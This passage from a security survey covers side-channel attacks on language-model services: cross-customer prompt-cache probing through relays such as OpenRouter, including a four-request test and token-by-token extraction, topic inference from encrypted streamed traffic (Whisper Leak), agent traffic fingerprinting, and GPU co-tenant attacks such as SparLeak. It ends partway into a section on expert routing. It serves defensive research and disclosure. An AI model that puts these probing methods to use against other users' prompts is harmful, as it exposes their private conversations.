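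*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI kept customers' caches apart, using one model from each between 12 November and 8 December 2025. It followed Gu and colleagues' method, with 250 pairs of requests per set-up, prompts of 4,096 random tokens and the same threshold of 10⁻⁸. Fahey added a second signal, the number of cached tokens that some providers report with each response so that customers can check their bills.

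The table gives the results for two different accounts. In the last column, each customer had stored their own provider key with OpenRouter, an option called "bring your own key".

| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found (p = 0.008) | Hits in all responses that gave a count (p = 0.002) | No sharing found (p = 0.69) |
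| Fireworks | No sharing found (p = 0.61) | Sharing found by timing (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing found (p = 0.61) |
| OpenAI | No sharing found (p = 0.69) | Hits in 4.8% of requests (p = 0.61) | No sharing found (p = 0.16) |

Timing alone would have exposed only Fireworks, where primed prompts took an average of 386 milliseconds and fresh ones 428. An attacker who can read the reported counts does not need timing, which was generally a poor guide at Groq. When one account directly repeated its own text there, the cached prompts were slower on average than the fresh ones, although the counts proved that the cache worked.

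The OpenAI result is the weakest of the three. Fahey's rule for the reported counts required hits in more than half of the requests, and 4.8% is far below that. But two accounts can't send the same 3,891 random letters by accident, so even a dozen hits show that the caches were not fully separate. Hits may have been rare because OpenAI stores cache entries on individual machines, and a request can reuse an entry only if it reaches the machine that holds it.

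Fahey first wrote to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the test code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation and heard nothing more.

### Where the customer's identity gets lost

Fahey's comparison could not isolate the cause because bringing one's own key changes several things at once, including the account, the capacity behind it and the route a request takes. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) isolated the cause by changing one component at a time. Sun, Cai and colleagues call it key pooling. The relay distinguishes between its customers, but the requests that reach the provider's cache carry an identity that many of those customers share.

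The test takes four requests. Alice and Bob have separate accounts with a relay, and P is a long random text that nobody has sent before.

1. Alice sends P.
2. Bob sends P.
3. Alice sends P again.
4. Bob sends an unrelated text of the same kind.

After each request they note how many tokens the provider read from its cache. The pattern [0, 1408, 1408, 0] means that Bob read an entry Alice had created. The first zero shows that P was new, Alice's hit when she repeats P shows that the cache was working throughout, and the final zero shows that the service doesn't report a hit for every request. If the caches are separate, the result is [0, 0, 1408, 0]. If Alice's repeat gets no hit, the test is inconclusive, because Bob's zero could then mean that the provider had never stored P or had already deleted it.

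Sun and colleagues ran the test on five open-source programs for operating a relay: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none chooses the provider key based on the customer. Three pick a new key for every request, so buying more keys spreads each customer's text over more caches. When two customers shared a key, all five programs produced [0, 1408, 1408, 0] with OpenAI and the same pattern with Anthropic, where the nonzero counts were between 1,066 and 1,074. The researchers set up the shared key themselves, so these ten results don't measure how many operators use one.

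A test at one provider varied the account and a cache label separately, in 15 trials run in random order. Bob hit Alice's cache entry in all five trials in which the two customers shared both the account and the label, and in none of the ten in which either differed. A relay can therefore leak by merging accounts or by dropping a label. In Sub2API, requests in OpenAI's format leaked, while requests to the Grok models carried a label computed from the customer's key and did not leak. In a chain of two relays, the second could overwrite the label the first had set, and the leak returned. A security check therefore has to cover every route through a relay, including those used only when a first attempt fails.

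#### How common the leak was on OpenRouter

For a broader view, Sun and colleagues selected the closed chat models in OpenRouter's daily top 50 from 26 July to 1 August 2026. This gave 28 model labels, the names under which OpenRouter lists models.

| Result | Labels |
|---|---|
| One account read the other's cache on at least one route | 12 |
| Caches separate on the tested route | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
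| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 labels accounted for 33.7% of the tokens that customers sent to the 28 models, and for 7.1% of all traffic on OpenRouter. Neither figure is the share of requests at risk, because a label can have several routes, some of which may be safe, and the tests used a single pair of accounts. The tests do show that the leak still existed on popular models more than eight months after Fahey's first message to OpenRouter. In a separate comparison on one OpenRouter route, Bob hit Alice's entries in five of five trials under OpenRouter's own keys and in none of five when each customer used their own key.

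Sun and colleagues also tested four commercial relays besides OpenRouter that run NewAPI or Sub2API, and three leaked on at least one route. One of the two Sub2API relays leaked in only 2 of 9 valid trials, and the other in only 1 of 8.

### Confirming a known text and reading an unknown one

The four-request test shows only that an attacker can confirm that someone is using a text the attacker already has, but this can still be useful. For instance, if an alleged system prompt of a well-known product appears online, a rival can send it through the relay to check whether anyone is using it. A hit doesn't identify the customer, although in a pool of three or four companies it may be obvious which one it is.

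Providers usually cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, but this minimum does little to protect people who use coding agents. Programs such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode put standing instructions and tool descriptions before whatever the user types. Copies of these texts are public, so an attacker can get a known opening long enough to meet the minimum. Sun and colleagues examined 17 of the texts and found that each has between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that stay the same on every run.

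To read unknown text, an attacker needs a cache signal that can confirm one token at a time, as in PROMPTPEEK. Sun and colleagues did this once on a commercial relay, with a Grok model. The victim's account sent about 960 words that the attacker knew, followed by eight secret words, each drawn from the same four, which gave 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. At the first position, the response reported 1,127 cached tokens for the right word and 1,126 for each of the three wrong ones.

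Because every guess also entered the cache, the researchers compared each reading with one from a matching prompt that the victim had never sent. As a control, they later repeated the whole run without the victim, and the one-token difference disappeared. The attack got all eight words right with 128 requests. Including the control run, the experiment took 258 requests and about 54 seconds.

The conditions were very favourable, and small changes were enough to prevent a recovery:

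- **More candidates.** Two runs with eight possible words per position stopped early, because in each of them one response missed even the known opening and could not be compared with the others.
- **Coarser counts.** Among eleven Grok labels on one relay, only one consistently reported single-token steps. Two reported only blocks of 128 tokens. In offline tests on 192 positions, counts in steps of eight tokens left just 16 or 17 that an attacker could identify.
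- **A larger vocabulary.** Eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 49,184 requests by the same procedure, before the control run. At the speed of the live experiment that is nearly three hours, during which the victim's entry has to stay in the cache and every request has to reach it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that they found no stable commercial setting in which an attacker could extract arbitrary text.

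Recent changes at the largest providers make such attacks harder still. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI saves and looks up cache entries only at set points, usually the end of a message or a point the developer has marked. Anthropic likewise writes an entry only at a marked point and identifies it by a hash of everything before that point. According to the providers' documentation, a guess therefore has to match the whole text up to one of these points, so an attacker learns nothing from correctly guessing only the next word inside a message. An attacker could still test a short final message with few possible values, such as yes or no.

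### Keeping customers apart behind a relay

Sun and colleagues propose giving each customer either their own account, which the provider keeps apart from others, or a label that stays with their requests all the way to the provider's cache. The relay has to compute this label from the customer's verified identity and a secret key. In a test with NewAPI and OpenAI, when customers could choose their own labels, the attacker chose the victim's label and hit the victim's cache entries in all three trials. When the relay computed the labels, the attacker hit none of the victim's entries in three trials, and each customer could still reuse their own cached text.

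Separate accounts are the stronger protection but are hard to get in large numbers. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a customer has to ask the company for another one. When customers call Anthropic directly, it separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Anthropic's *Workspaces* gives a default limit of 1,000 per organisation, up from the 100 that Sun and colleagues recorded in August 2026. A relay that spread 10 million users evenly over 1,000 workspaces would still have 10,000 users sharing each one.

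Full separation is also expensive, because every customer then pays to process the same public instructions. Sun and colleagues suggest sharing the public opening and inserting the label just before the first private token. They estimated the effect by replaying 5,713 requests from real chat logs behind five public agent openings. Compared with unrestricted sharing, sharing only the opening raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%, while separating everything raised it by 129% to 214%. These figures assume typical prices for cached tokens and leave out any effect on the provider's capacity. The replay exposed no private tokens.

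### What the companies now document

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that different organisations never share a cache. This protects their direct customers from each other, but not the customers of a relay that sends everyone's requests through a single organisation.

OpenAI's current guide addresses this case too. It recommends that developers use a separate `prompt_cache_key`, a value attached to each request, for each customer, partly because this "helps prevent cache-hit probing across customers". Earlier papers by Fahey and by Sun and colleagues both warned against relying on this field for security, which OpenAI then described as a way to steer requests to suitable machines. The new wording is stronger but is not a guarantee. The guide mostly refers to separate "cache accounting", although one passage says that the key separates reuse. If the key separated only the reported counts,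 an attacker could still try to measure response times.

The key also applies to a whole request, so two customers with different keys can't share even a cached public opening. A relay that follows OpenAI's advice would probably have an overhead closer to that of full separation than to the 1.7% to 2.5%.

OpenAI keeps cache entries for its newer models for at least 30 minutes, and developers can pay to keep them for 12 hours, which gives an attacker more time. Anthropic keeps entries for five minutes by default, and customers can pay to extend this to an hour. Anthropic says that, for most of its models, it holds the cached values and hashes in memory for that period and then deletes them.

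According to its caching guide, OpenRouter sends a customer's follow-up requests to the same provider so that they hit the cache, and customers can read the number of cached tokens in every response. Customers can also choose the provider themselves. These features save money, but they also let an attacker send requests to a particular provider and see whether they hit the cache, as the audits did.

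OpenRouter's clearest public position on caching, which predates both relay audits, is a post on its site titled *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025). Clark argues that automatic caching does not count as storing customers' data, because providers keep only lists of numbers for a short time and turning these back into text is difficult. OpenRouter therefore lets such services qualify for its "zero data retention" setting. This reasoning addresses the risk that somebody might read the stored values, but a cache probe doesn't need to read them because the attacker learns from the cache hit itself. A customer who chooses zero data retention may still share a cache with strangers.

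### Plainer leaks

Most people who use a chatbot in a browser face a simpler risk. Chatbot sites often load scripts from advertising and analytics companies, and these scripts can read the page. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) visited 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and the rest for health, legal or educational questions. They accepted the default settings, typed in test questions and recorded the data the browser sent. Outside trackers received conversation titles on 21 sites and the user's exact words on nine.

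The titles usually leak by accident. A chatbot site gives each conversation a short title based on the first question, and often uses it as the title of the web page. Trackers routinely collect page titles, which are headlines on a news site but on a chatbot site may reveal that someone is asking about anxiety medication. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address, so the tracking company could connect the question to a person. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 popular chatbots, found that 15 shared conversation addresses or identifiers with outside companies, and that private chat modes substantially reduced tracking.

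An advertising tracker on a chatbot site can receive text it could not have guessed, often with a name attached, without an attack. A cache probe only tells an attacker whether a text they already have is in the cache. For someone typing a medical question into a chatbot site, the tracker is clearly the more likely leak. A company that calls a model from its own software loads no advertising scripts, so it matters more whether the company uses its own API key or one that a relay shares among customers.

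## Inferring topics from encrypted chatbot traffic: Whisper Leak

Whisper Leak is an attack that lets someone who can watch a user's network connection, but cannot decrypt it, judge whether the user asked a chatbot about a chosen topic. The attacker records the encrypted packets of the chatbot's answer and examines their sizes and timing. Keeping customers' caches separate does not prevent this. To learn what traffic on the topic looks like, the attacker first sends many questions to the same service and records the replies. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, published the attack in November 2025 after testing it on 28 models.

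### What encryption leaves visible

Microsoft explains in its announcement of the attack that encryption adds the same number of bytes to every message only if it uses a stream cipher, such as ChaCha20 or AES-GCM. An observer who knows that number can subtract it to get the message's length. Block ciphers encrypt text in chunks of, for example, 16 bytes, and rounding up to whole chunks obscures the exact length of a short message.

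Streaming reveals a length and a delay for every token or small group of tokens, whereas an answer sent in one piece would reveal only one of each. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, gives the example of an answer about Portugal. The packet with the token "Port" was 95 bytes long, and the next, with "ug", was 93. Subtracting the 91 bytes that are constant across packets leaves the token lengths, 4 and 2.

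A packet that carries several tokens can still reveal how many it holds and their combined length, because each token can bring its own formatting. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's API adds about 264 bytes of formatting per token. An 804-byte packet must therefore contain three tokens, with 792 bytes of formatting (3 × 264) and 12 characters of text in total.

### Earlier attacks on streamed answers

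*What Was Your Prompt?*, a 2024 paper by Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky, describes an attack that reconstructs chatbot answers from token lengths. The attacker extracts the sequence of lengths from the traffic and gives it to a language model trained to write sentences that fit. According to Cloudflare, the attack reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55% under ideal conditions. The attacker cannot check which reconstructions are right. Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models.

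Cloudflare responded by adding a field with a random number of filler characters to every streamed message. In its published example, the token " a" is sent with 29 filler characters and the token " southern" with 2, so the shorter word produces the longer packet. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI now pads the traffic of its chat site, and that its API no longer groups tokens in the fixed pairs the original attack relied on.

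A second kind of attack uses speculative decoding. When the large model accepts several tokens drafted by the small model, the server sends them together, so the number of tokens in each burst shows how predictable the text was. The February 2026 Schneier on Security blog post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* presents two papers on such leaks. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical advice from coding help on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

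The other paper, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested an attack that tries to identify which of 50 known prompts a user sent. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. The attack succeeded 78% to 100% of the time when the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, was low. When it was high, the attack succeeded 24% to 99.6% of the time, depending on how the system drafted its tokens. For systems that draft from a store of text, the researchers also extracted the stored text at more than 25 tokens per second.

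Whether bursts still reveal the topic depends on the service. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which of ten medical topics each conversation was about, using only the number of tokens per burst. They were right for 73% of conversations on DeepSeek's API, which predicts several tokens at a time, but for only 11% on OpenAI's API for GPT-4o, about the same as guessing. They suspect that OpenAI either uses further optimisations or deliberately rearranges its packets.

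### The Whisper Leak experiment

In Whisper Leak, the attacker tries to determine only whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. This is easier than recovering the text, and it lets the attack work on services that group tokens.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of the 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, which they sent once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical and prompt caches could not distort the timing. For every answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them.

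The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on each model's traffic: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order; and DistilBERT, a small language model. For DistilBERT, they translated the measurements into an artificial vocabulary of 50 "words" for sizes and 50 for gaps. In each of five trials, they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for the test, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings they had not seen.

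The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve shows how precision changes as the attacker lowers the threshold to catch more of the target conversations. A perfect attack scores 100%, while random guessing scores about 50% because nearly half of the test conversations were about the target topic.

The table gives the best result for eight of the models. The last column is a projection for traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every conversation about money laundering, at a threshold that catches a fifth of the money laundering conversations.

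| Model and provider | Tokens per message (estimate) | AUPRC | Projected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
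| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% |

In McDonald and Bar Or's results, 12 models scored above 98% and 17 above 97%, although their text says 17 exceeded 98%. For most models, sizes alone were enough. With Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% using only sizes and 64% using only timing. GPT-4o mini leaked more at OpenAI than at Microsoft, so leakage depends on how a service sends its answers as well as on the model.

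### How much the 100% precision proves

Seventeen models reached a projected precision of 100% at true-positive rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and eight of them also did so at 50%. If these projections hold, someone monitoring ordinary traffic to those seventeen models could find one in five conversations about money laundering without flagging any on other topics. Microsoft describes this as a practical threat but notes that the volume and diversity of the test data limit the estimates.

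McDonald and Bar Or measured the classifier's error rates on a test set with roughly equal numbers of target and unrelated conversations. They then used those rates to calculate the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations per target, a ratio they did not test. A projected precision of 100% means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test.

The test was too small for such a projection. The published figures point to about 2,343 unrelated conversations per test, a fifth of the 11,716. Four models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% at a true-positive rate of 50%, which is the result of a single false alarm:

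0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) = 10.5%

Misclassifying a single unrelated question, such as one about rainbows or job interviews, would therefore lower the estimated precision from 100% to 10.5%. By the statistical rule of three, finding no false positives in 2,343 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3 / 2,343, or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who catches a fifth of the target conversations would have a precision of about 1.5%. To demonstrate a precision of 95%, the researchers would have needed to test nearly three million unrelated conversations without a false positive.

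The choice of topic also made the task easier. Many of the 100 phrasings amount to the same yes-or-no question, and a chatbot would probably answer most of them similarly. The classifiers may have learned to recognise this stock answer rather than the subject of money laundering. A government looking for people discussing a protest would face far more varied conversations.

The unrelated questions covered many subjects, but all were single questions of the sort that people post on Quora. Real traffic includes long conversations, uploaded documents and programming sessions. A random selection from Quora also contains few questions on topics close to the target, such as tax evasion, and these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

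McDonald and Bar Or regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. When they trained classifiers on data from 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. Longer conversations might also reveal more. They concede that the variety and noise of real traffic could make the attack less effective.

#### Other topics, and whole conversations

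Zhang and colleagues tested more topics in *NetEcho*. They monitored connections to commercial services during conversations that used descriptions of symptoms or clauses from contracts, with ten possible topics in each field. Using both token counts and lengths, a classifier identified the correct topic for 94% of medical and 89% of legal conversations on DeepSeek's API, and for 73% and 81% on the API for GPT-4o. With 100 legal topics of very unequal frequency, it was still right about 80% of the time on the GPT-4o API. The attack can therefore separate closely related subjects, which Whisper Leak did not test. But every conversation belonged to one of the listed topics, so these figures give little indication of how often the attack would raise false alarms in general traffic.

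In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also try to recover entire conversations. The attacker sends thousands of questions to the service the victim uses and records the traffic, then looks for recordings that resemble the victim's. A language model uses these as examples to write an answer that fits the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the prompt. The researchers report an average success rate of 95%, but they count a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original.

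This standard is easy to meet for the medical conversations, because all the prompts followed a similar form and the examples retrieved from the attacker's own collection already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning before any reconstruction. The legal answers are a better test. On DeepSeek's chat site, reconstruction raised the letter-by-letter similarity from 0.42 to 0.90, which is close to reading the text. On the GPT-4o API, it rose only to 0.49.

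### What an agent's traffic reveals

An AI agent that searches the web, runs code or creates images produces more varied traffic than a chatbot that only writes. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this variety to identify GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for particular jobs and share. When one of these agents makes an image, for example, it sends some text, pauses, and then causes a large burst of data.

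AgentPrint divides a recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction. A neural network trained on these counts picked the right agent out of 50 in 86.7% of cases. In a more realistic test, where users could also talk to agents that were not on the list, the median F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.80. These results came from ChatGPT's own site, one of the few places where answers are both padded and grouped, so an observer can still identify an agent when token lengths are hidden.

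However, the test conversations were unusually easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special function, because an email-writing agent asked a casual question about health responds like any other agent. They also assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time and that other web activity does not interfere.

The agents a person uses can reveal their occupation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and let the attacker name the three most likely. The right group was among them for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations. Three random guesses would include the right group a quarter of the time if the groups were equally common. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, but the researchers worked from these people's preferences among agents and simulated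 the errors of traffic analysis, rather than following anyone's connection over time.

#### A benchmark with locally hosted models

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of inference on one public traffic dataset. The dataset contains 60,000 exchanges with ten models, and several thousand runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on tasks such as fixing software, analysing contracts or answering clinical questions.

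| What the observer infers | Headline accuracy | Accuracy in the detailed results | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models is answering | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of 10 tasks a team of agents is doing | up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% | 10% |

The lower figure for prompts comes from a stricter test that used only the traffic from the answers. Question lengths differed greatly between categories, so including them would have made the categories easier to identify.

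Although the title refers to cloud services, Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server, which sent each piece of text as soon as it was ready and did not pad or group tokens. All the agents in the team experiments used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The observer also knew where each exchange began and ended, and chose from a list that always contained the right answer. Accuracy fell modestly, from 98.5% to 92.2%, when the list grew from 5 models to 20, though 20 is still a short list.

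Part of the signal may come from the serving software rather than the models. The smallest burst in an answer was nearly the same size every time for a given model, but there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that closing messages or other technical records could explain this. A provider could presumably remove the difference by giving these records a standard length.

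In tests on teams of agents, an observer who saw only one agent's traffic identified the team's task with 66.5% accuracy when all the agents talked to each other directly, and with 78.0% when a central planner coordinated them. After the researchers removed every feature based on packet or burst size, the observer could still identify the task from the order and timing of the work, with 54.0% and 58.7% accuracy respectively. A classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one way of organising the team and tested on the other, so an attacker would need to know roughly how a company's agents work together.

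Identifying the model reveals little about a user by itself, but it can help with the other attacks. McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate classifier for each model, and an attacker who does the same has to know which model is in use to choose the right classifier.

### Padding, grouping and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, measuring padding on Microsoft's live service and simulating the other two on traffic from OpenAI. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini, one of the models that the defences helped least.

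| Defence | What it hides | What it costs | AUPRC without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The length of each token | Some extra bytes per message | 97.5%, 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Individual lengths and gaps | Text appears in jumps, slightly later | 98.2%, 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets | Which packets contain text, and the gaps between them | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1%, 93.3% |

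Padding leaves the timing unchanged. Random filler also tends to average out over a long answer, so an observer can still estimate the total length. McDonald and Bar Or think timing and total length explain most of the leakage that remained. They judge that padding probably makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk with current methods, and Microsoft says the same of its own service. The AUPRC can't confirm this, because it averages over all thresholds, while a surveillance agency would care about precision at the strictest ones. A score of 92.9% is also slightly higher than Claude 3 Haiku's score without deliberate padding.

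Padding protects some services more than others. For *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues simulated padding that left the attacker with little more than the number of tokens in each burst. With that information, an attacker would be reduced to guessing on the GPT-4o API but would still identify the right medical topic nearly three times out of four on DeepSeek's API. A service that drafts several tokens at a time therefore has to disguise its bursts as well as add padding.

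McDonald and Bar Or found in simulations that sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but not for GPT-4o mini, and they don't know why. Results from services that already group tokens are less encouraging. Alibaba's service sent 4.4 tokens at a time and was among the most exposed. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55, and the attack still did much better than guessing. Larger groups also make the text appear in noticeable jumps, which defeats the purpose of streaming.

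Adding fake packets does not slow the text, but it uses more bandwidth, and its effectiveness varied widely. When the attacker used only packet sizes, fake packets cut the AUPRC for Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the *NetEcho* simulations, adding one fake packet for every five real ones lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. With one for every two, accuracy on DeepSeek's API fell to about 23%, but the attack still identified the topic of 83% of medical and 90% of legal conversations with a chatbot built on GPT. That chatbot became much safer only when the number of packets doubled, but the attack was still right about a third of the time.

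A service could also send packets of equal size at fixed intervals. This gives strong protection, but the service must send empty packets whenever the model is slow and hold text back whenever it is fast. The waste would be considerable for agents, which may pause for a long time while a tool runs.

### Which providers have acted

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models on its Azure cloud. The results for all 28 models predate these fixes. Several other providers declined to change anything, and some never replied despite repeated messages.

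OpenAI's fix resembles Cloudflare's. Each streamed message includes an extra field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length. Microsoft adopted the same method for Azure, and the padding results given above come from its tests there. Microsoft also reports that OpenAI's version substantially reduces the attack's success, but gives no figure. Mistral uses a similar field. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens at the time of the tests. McDonald and Bar Or attribute this to a wish to send fewer messages rather than to security.

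In *NetEcho* (October 2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed seven common ways of running a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chat sites that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. They knew of no company except Cloudflare that padded API traffic. But OpenAI had added its padding field two months earlier, so their results for the GPT-4o API may be based on traffic from before that change.

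Many companies build their own chatbot on a provider's API. Zhang and colleagues found that such a chatbot, for example a medical or legal service, can be easier to spy on than the model behind it, and that the provider cannot fix this alone. The provider may pad or group the tokens it sends to the company's server, but the server unpacks them and streams the text to the user over a separate connection, often one token at a time. When the researchers built a chatbot this way on a GPT model with a popular web framework, they recognised 92% of medical topics from the user's connection, compared with 73% on the API itself.

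Zhang and colleagues argue that padding is rare because it requires changes to a widely used streaming format and could break existing software. The obstacle seems smaller than this, because Cloudflare added padding in an extra field without requiring any changes from customers. Several large providers have since done much the same. Companies that run their own chat interface would still have to add padding on the final connection to the user.

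Users have few ways to protect themselves. Microsoft advises them to avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, to prefer providers that have introduced protections, and to use a VPN, which sends all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN makes it harder for the owner of a café's Wi-Fi to see which service somebody is using, but the tunnel can preserve the sizes and timing of packets. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on agents that observers can often recognise websites despite a VPN.

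Microsoft also suggests turning streaming off where a service allows it. The user then has to wait for the complete answer, and an observer can no longer see the pattern in which parts of it arrive but can still measure how long it took. In *Time Will Tell* (2024), Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie used total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer, then used that estimate to infer which language a model was translating into.

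## Observing another tenant's model on the same hardware

Padding can disguise a chatbot's answers on the network, but it doesn't help if the attacker's program runs on the machine that hosts the model. The operating system and the GPU stop that program from reading the model's memory, but the program can still time its own memory accesses, which take longer when the model is using the same parts of the chip.

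### What programs on one GPU share

Cloud operators can let several tenants use one GPU by switching rapidly between their programs. The programs then share the L2 cache, a fast memory for recently used data, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a table the chip uses to find each fixed-size block, or page, of memory. They also share the controllers that fetch data from the GPU's main memory.

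The cache and the TLB can hold only a small part of the data in use. When the model's data displaces the attacker's, the attacker's next access to the displaced data is slower. The delay shows that the model has used the same part of the cache, but not what it read there.

Serving systems that skip some work depending on the input leave a trace of that input. Lookup tables have a similar effect, because the memory location a program reads depends on the item it looks up. *SparSEEty* explains that people long considered language models resistant to side channels because the models did much the same work for every text.

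### Sparse attention and SparLeak

To produce a token, a model normally reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens. With sparse attention, it first estimates which of them matter and reads only those, for example the top 10%. Long prompts then take much less work to process, but the model reads different parts of memory for different texts.

*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack. The victim is a service that puts the same public instructions before every question, as many open-source agents do. A question about asthma makes the model attend to different parts of these instructions than a question about obesity does. The attacker already knows the instructions, so they can learn something about the question just by finding out which parts the model attends to. The attack works even if the serving software keeps customers' prompt caches separate.

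The attacker's program monitors the memory pages that hold the instructions' keys and values. While the model processes the question, contention in the L2 cache shows roughly how often it reads each page. While the model writes the answer, the TLB shows which pages it reads for each token. A page holds the entries of several tokens, so the attacker has to estimate each token's share of the reads. The attacker then uses classifiers they have trained on known questions to infer attributes of the question and words of the answer from the pattern.

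Chen and colleagues tested the attack on an Nvidia L20 GPU, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with three kinds of sparse attention. On average, the attack identified an attribute of the question 90.9% of the time and reconstructed 87.3% of the tokens in an answer. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the nine combinations of model and sparse attention for six of the ten attributes. The rate for guessing assumes that all values of an attribute are equally common.

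| Attribute of the question | Possible values | Guessing | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 60 | 1.7% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Age group | 8 | 12.5% | 62.0% | 99.8% |
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Blood type | 8 | 12.5% | 55.2% | 99.8% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 1.4% | 80.3% | 94.8% |
| Legal domain | 15 | 6.7% | 87.6% | 95.6% |

The attack's success depended more on the kind of sparse attention than on the model. Its success rate for attributes averaged 95.5% when a small trained predictor chose which tokens to read, and 86.4% when the system chose them by the strength of the model's internal signals.

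The 87.3% for answers is less impressive than it sounds. The attacker chooses each token from a list compiled in advance from answers to similar questions, so the attacker can't recover a surname or account number that isn't on the list. The health questions were also uniform, because the researchers filled templates with entries from a dataset. Someone who asks about an illness in their own words and mentions two others would be harder to classify.

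The attack also requires that the GPU be unpartitioned and that the public instructions stay in the same place in memory from one request to the next. The attacker must profile the model beforehand, which took about an hour for the attributes and 13 to 20 hours for the answers. An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can send questions to the service and record the traces they leave, which worked almost as well (91.0% and 86.7%). The method follows one answer token by token, but a busy server decodes many customers' answers as a batch. The reads for these answers would overlap in the same pages, and the attacker would have to separate them.

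The attacker's monitoring program lengthened the model's processing time by less than 8% in the worst case, about as much as ordinary fluctuations in load do, so the slowdown wouldn't reveal the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. Replacing 30% of them cut the attack's overall success against Llama 3 8B from 90% to 73%, but it also lowered the quality score of the model's answers from 0.48 to 0.16, a loss few operators would accept. Reading extra pages would hide the pattern without harming the answers, but it would lose some of the time that sparse attention saves.

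### Expert routing

Many recent models skip work by using a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token based on the token and its context. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), someone who knows which experts the model picked can recover nearly all of the text.

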